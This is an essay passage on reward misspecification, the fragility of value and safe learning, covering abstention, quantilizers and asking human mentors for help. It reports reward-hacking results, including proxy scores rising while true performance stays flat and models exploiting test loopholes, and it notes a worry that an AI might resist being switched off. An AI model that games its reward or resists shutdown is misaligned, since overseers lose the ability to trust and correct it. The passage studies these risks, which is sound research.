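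Good benchmark results can also mislead developers about how well a reward model will work for training a language model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested some reward models that were trained on different prompts from the language model they were meant to improve, or built on a different underlying model. These reward models did well on the benchmark and at picking the best of several finished answers, but lagged when used for reinforcement learning.

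In an experiment on legal reasoning, *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked about 15,000 scored answers during training. The average score the model was trained to maximise rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while a measure of true performance stayed near zero. Answers grew by 87 words on average, and many reached the length limit. Wahi reports a similar effect without any retraining. After the instructions for a defect-detection system were changed automatically, its pass rate with an AI judge rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new instructions used words that the judge tended to reward, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

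*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a test of reward hacking in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6 per cent of the time and a variant trained with reinforcement learning did so 13.9 per cent of the time. The survey calls this result suggestive, since it concerns a single family of models.

These measurements show that optimisation can find errors that ordinary tests miss. They are weaker evidence that optimisation leads to disaster, because true performance stayed flat in both the legal experiment and Wahi's example. None of these measurements tested verdicts about what is okay to do.

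### Is value fragile?

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky made the much stronger claim that a future not shaped by goals inherited reliably and in detail from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". This fragility claim is about how much is lost if a description of human values is slightly wrong, which is a separate question from how long that description has to be (the complexity of value).

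Critics reply that the errors may be too small to matter. *On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile while someone is defining them but fairly robust afterwards. Let U be the true score, and suppose that the learned score is U + W, where the error W is always between 0 and 1. Let *x* be the best state according to U, and *y* the state that the agent chooses. Since *y* has the highest learned score,

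U(*y*) + W(*y*) ≥ U(*x*) + W(*x*)

and therefore U(*y*) ≥ U(*x*) − 1. However hard the agent optimises, it loses at most one unit of value, which may be a very small part of what is at stake.

This is compatible with the theorem about the spike, because W is small everywhere, while the spike is a large error in a tiny region. Examples can usually show only that a learner's errors are rare, but they can show more if the possible rules are simple enough. Suppose that every circumstance in the toy world is equally common, and that both Joe and the learner use conjunctions with at most three requirements. Any two different rules then disagree in at least 12.5 per cent of circumstances, so a learner who is right in 95 per cent of them must be using Joe's rule and be right in all of them. This does not hold for long disjunctions, because two of them may differ by a single entry. How fragile a planner's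 values are to a learner's mistakes therefore depends partly on whether the planner's verdict property is compact.

In a discussion of the essay, one commenter objected that an agent may produce plenty of something it isn't trying to maximise. People today produce a great deal of carbon dioxide without aiming to. An omitted good could likewise survive as a by-product, or because it is useful for something else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model excludes this possibility, because every attribute in it uses resources that the agent could put to other uses.

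The critics' other reply is that people may catch the errors in time. Yudkowsky's argument is most convincing if someone writes down a score, hands it to a very powerful agent and can never change it. Neth discusses "chill optimization", which means optimising the best available score, stopping if things get worse, and then looking for a better score. This requires people to notice when things are getting worse, but not to measure everything they value. Neth finds this plausible for public policy, but warns that an AI system might not let anyone switch it off.

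Cross and colleagues worry that a powerful system might go out of control without warning, and favour limiting how hard it optimises. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random from a top fraction of acts instead of choosing the best one. If that fraction is one in a thousand, and 1 in 100,000 of all acts are terrible, it picks a terrible act at most 1 per cent of the time, however many acts it considers.

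### Choosing what to ask

A learner who can choose her questions can ask Joe, before any flood happens, whether it would be okay to take a boat during one. A single answer reveals the exception, but she has to think of the question. If she picks circumstances at random, she will need 100,000 questions on average to reach a circumstance that the exception covers. She would do much better if she could see descriptions of the circumstances she will face, even without verdicts, because she could then ask about whatever had become more common.

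Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that people repeatedly give the agent a new score. Each score is based on the attributes for which an extra unit of resources would do the most and the least good at that moment, and the agent keeps all the others fixed. Under their assumptions, this leads to the best attainable state. Neth objects that people would have to measure every attribute and how much it matters, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a simplified score.

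An answer that reveals a weight or a general exception can settle many cases. But if the number of unrelated disjuncts has no limit, each answer settles only one of them, and no finite number of questions reveals them all.

### Knowing when to stop

Goel and colleagues let the learner stop when she can't act reliably. She keeps several rules that all fit her training examples, follows one, and stops as soon as another gives a different verdict. Suppose all her examples come from dry days. "No pain" and "no pain and dry" both fit these examples, so she can act on painless cases until it rains, when the two rules give different verdicts.

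The method needs labelled examples from the old environment and unlabelled records of an expert's progress through the new one. Goel and colleagues prove that the learner can compare her rule with a small random set of rival rules. Twenty rivals are enough for her to stop in time, on average, in at least 95 per cent of the recorded cases. The number of records she needs grows with the logarithm of the number of possible rules. For individual predictions, *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) describes similar guarantees for classes with a finite VC dimension, and reports a proof that the learner needs unlabelled examples.

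If disjunctions can be of any length, then for every circumstance the learner hasn't seen, one rule that fits her examples permits the act and another forbids it. To be sure of avoiding mistakes, she would have to withhold judgment in every new case, which would make her no more useful than a list of the verdicts she had already heard.

She could instead try to recognise unfamiliar circumstances without comparing rules. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves that this is impossible in some settings and gives conditions under which it is possible. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that it can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar cases never overlap. A detector can also react to the wrong differences. It may treat taking a boat in a flood as an ordinary theft, and flag a painless act in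 a foreign country as unfamiliar even though the usual verdict applies.

### Deferring to people

When the learner stops, she can ask someone what to do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyses an agent that can consult a mentor at any step. Each act carries some chance of irreparable harm, and the agent's chance of avoiding such harm altogether is the product of its chances of avoiding it at each step, so small risks accumulate. An agent that makes 5,000 mistakes, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster, has less than a 1 per cent chance of avoiding disaster.

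Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent must either ask its mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the possible circumstances into many sections and sets the right act in each independently, much as the coin-toss plan does. If the agent asks too rarely, it has to guess in most sections.

They also give an algorithm that does nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. The mentor's rule must come either from a class with finite VC dimension, in which case the circumstances must not be too concentrated, or from a class that meets a stricter condition. Copying what the mentor did in a similar case must also be nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. The agent mostly follows its best current rule, but asks when a case is far from any in which the mentor chose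 the act that rule recommends. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) develops this approach for settings in which an agent's acts can permanently change its situation.

The agent may become independent extremely slowly. If *n* numbers describe each circumstance, the proven upper limit on the share of cases in which it asks falls roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of cases. With 20 such numbers, T would have to grow by a factor of 2⁸², or about 5 × 10²⁴, to halve that limit. A real agent might ask much less often than the limit allows. But if the number of disjuncts is unbounded, the VC dimension is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies.

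Deferring still works well when the shift makes a few rare disjuncts common. Once Joe's exception covers 20 per cent of circumstances, a learner who consults him has a 95 per cent chance of meeting it within 14 cases. If she can then recognise it, she no longer has to ask about it, even if his plan contains infinitely many other exceptions. The others matter only if they keep coming up, or if one mistake can do irreparable harm.

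Deferring to Joe is different in circumstances he has never considered. He may have to decide on the spot, and his answer then adds a verdict to his plan instead of revealing one that was already there.
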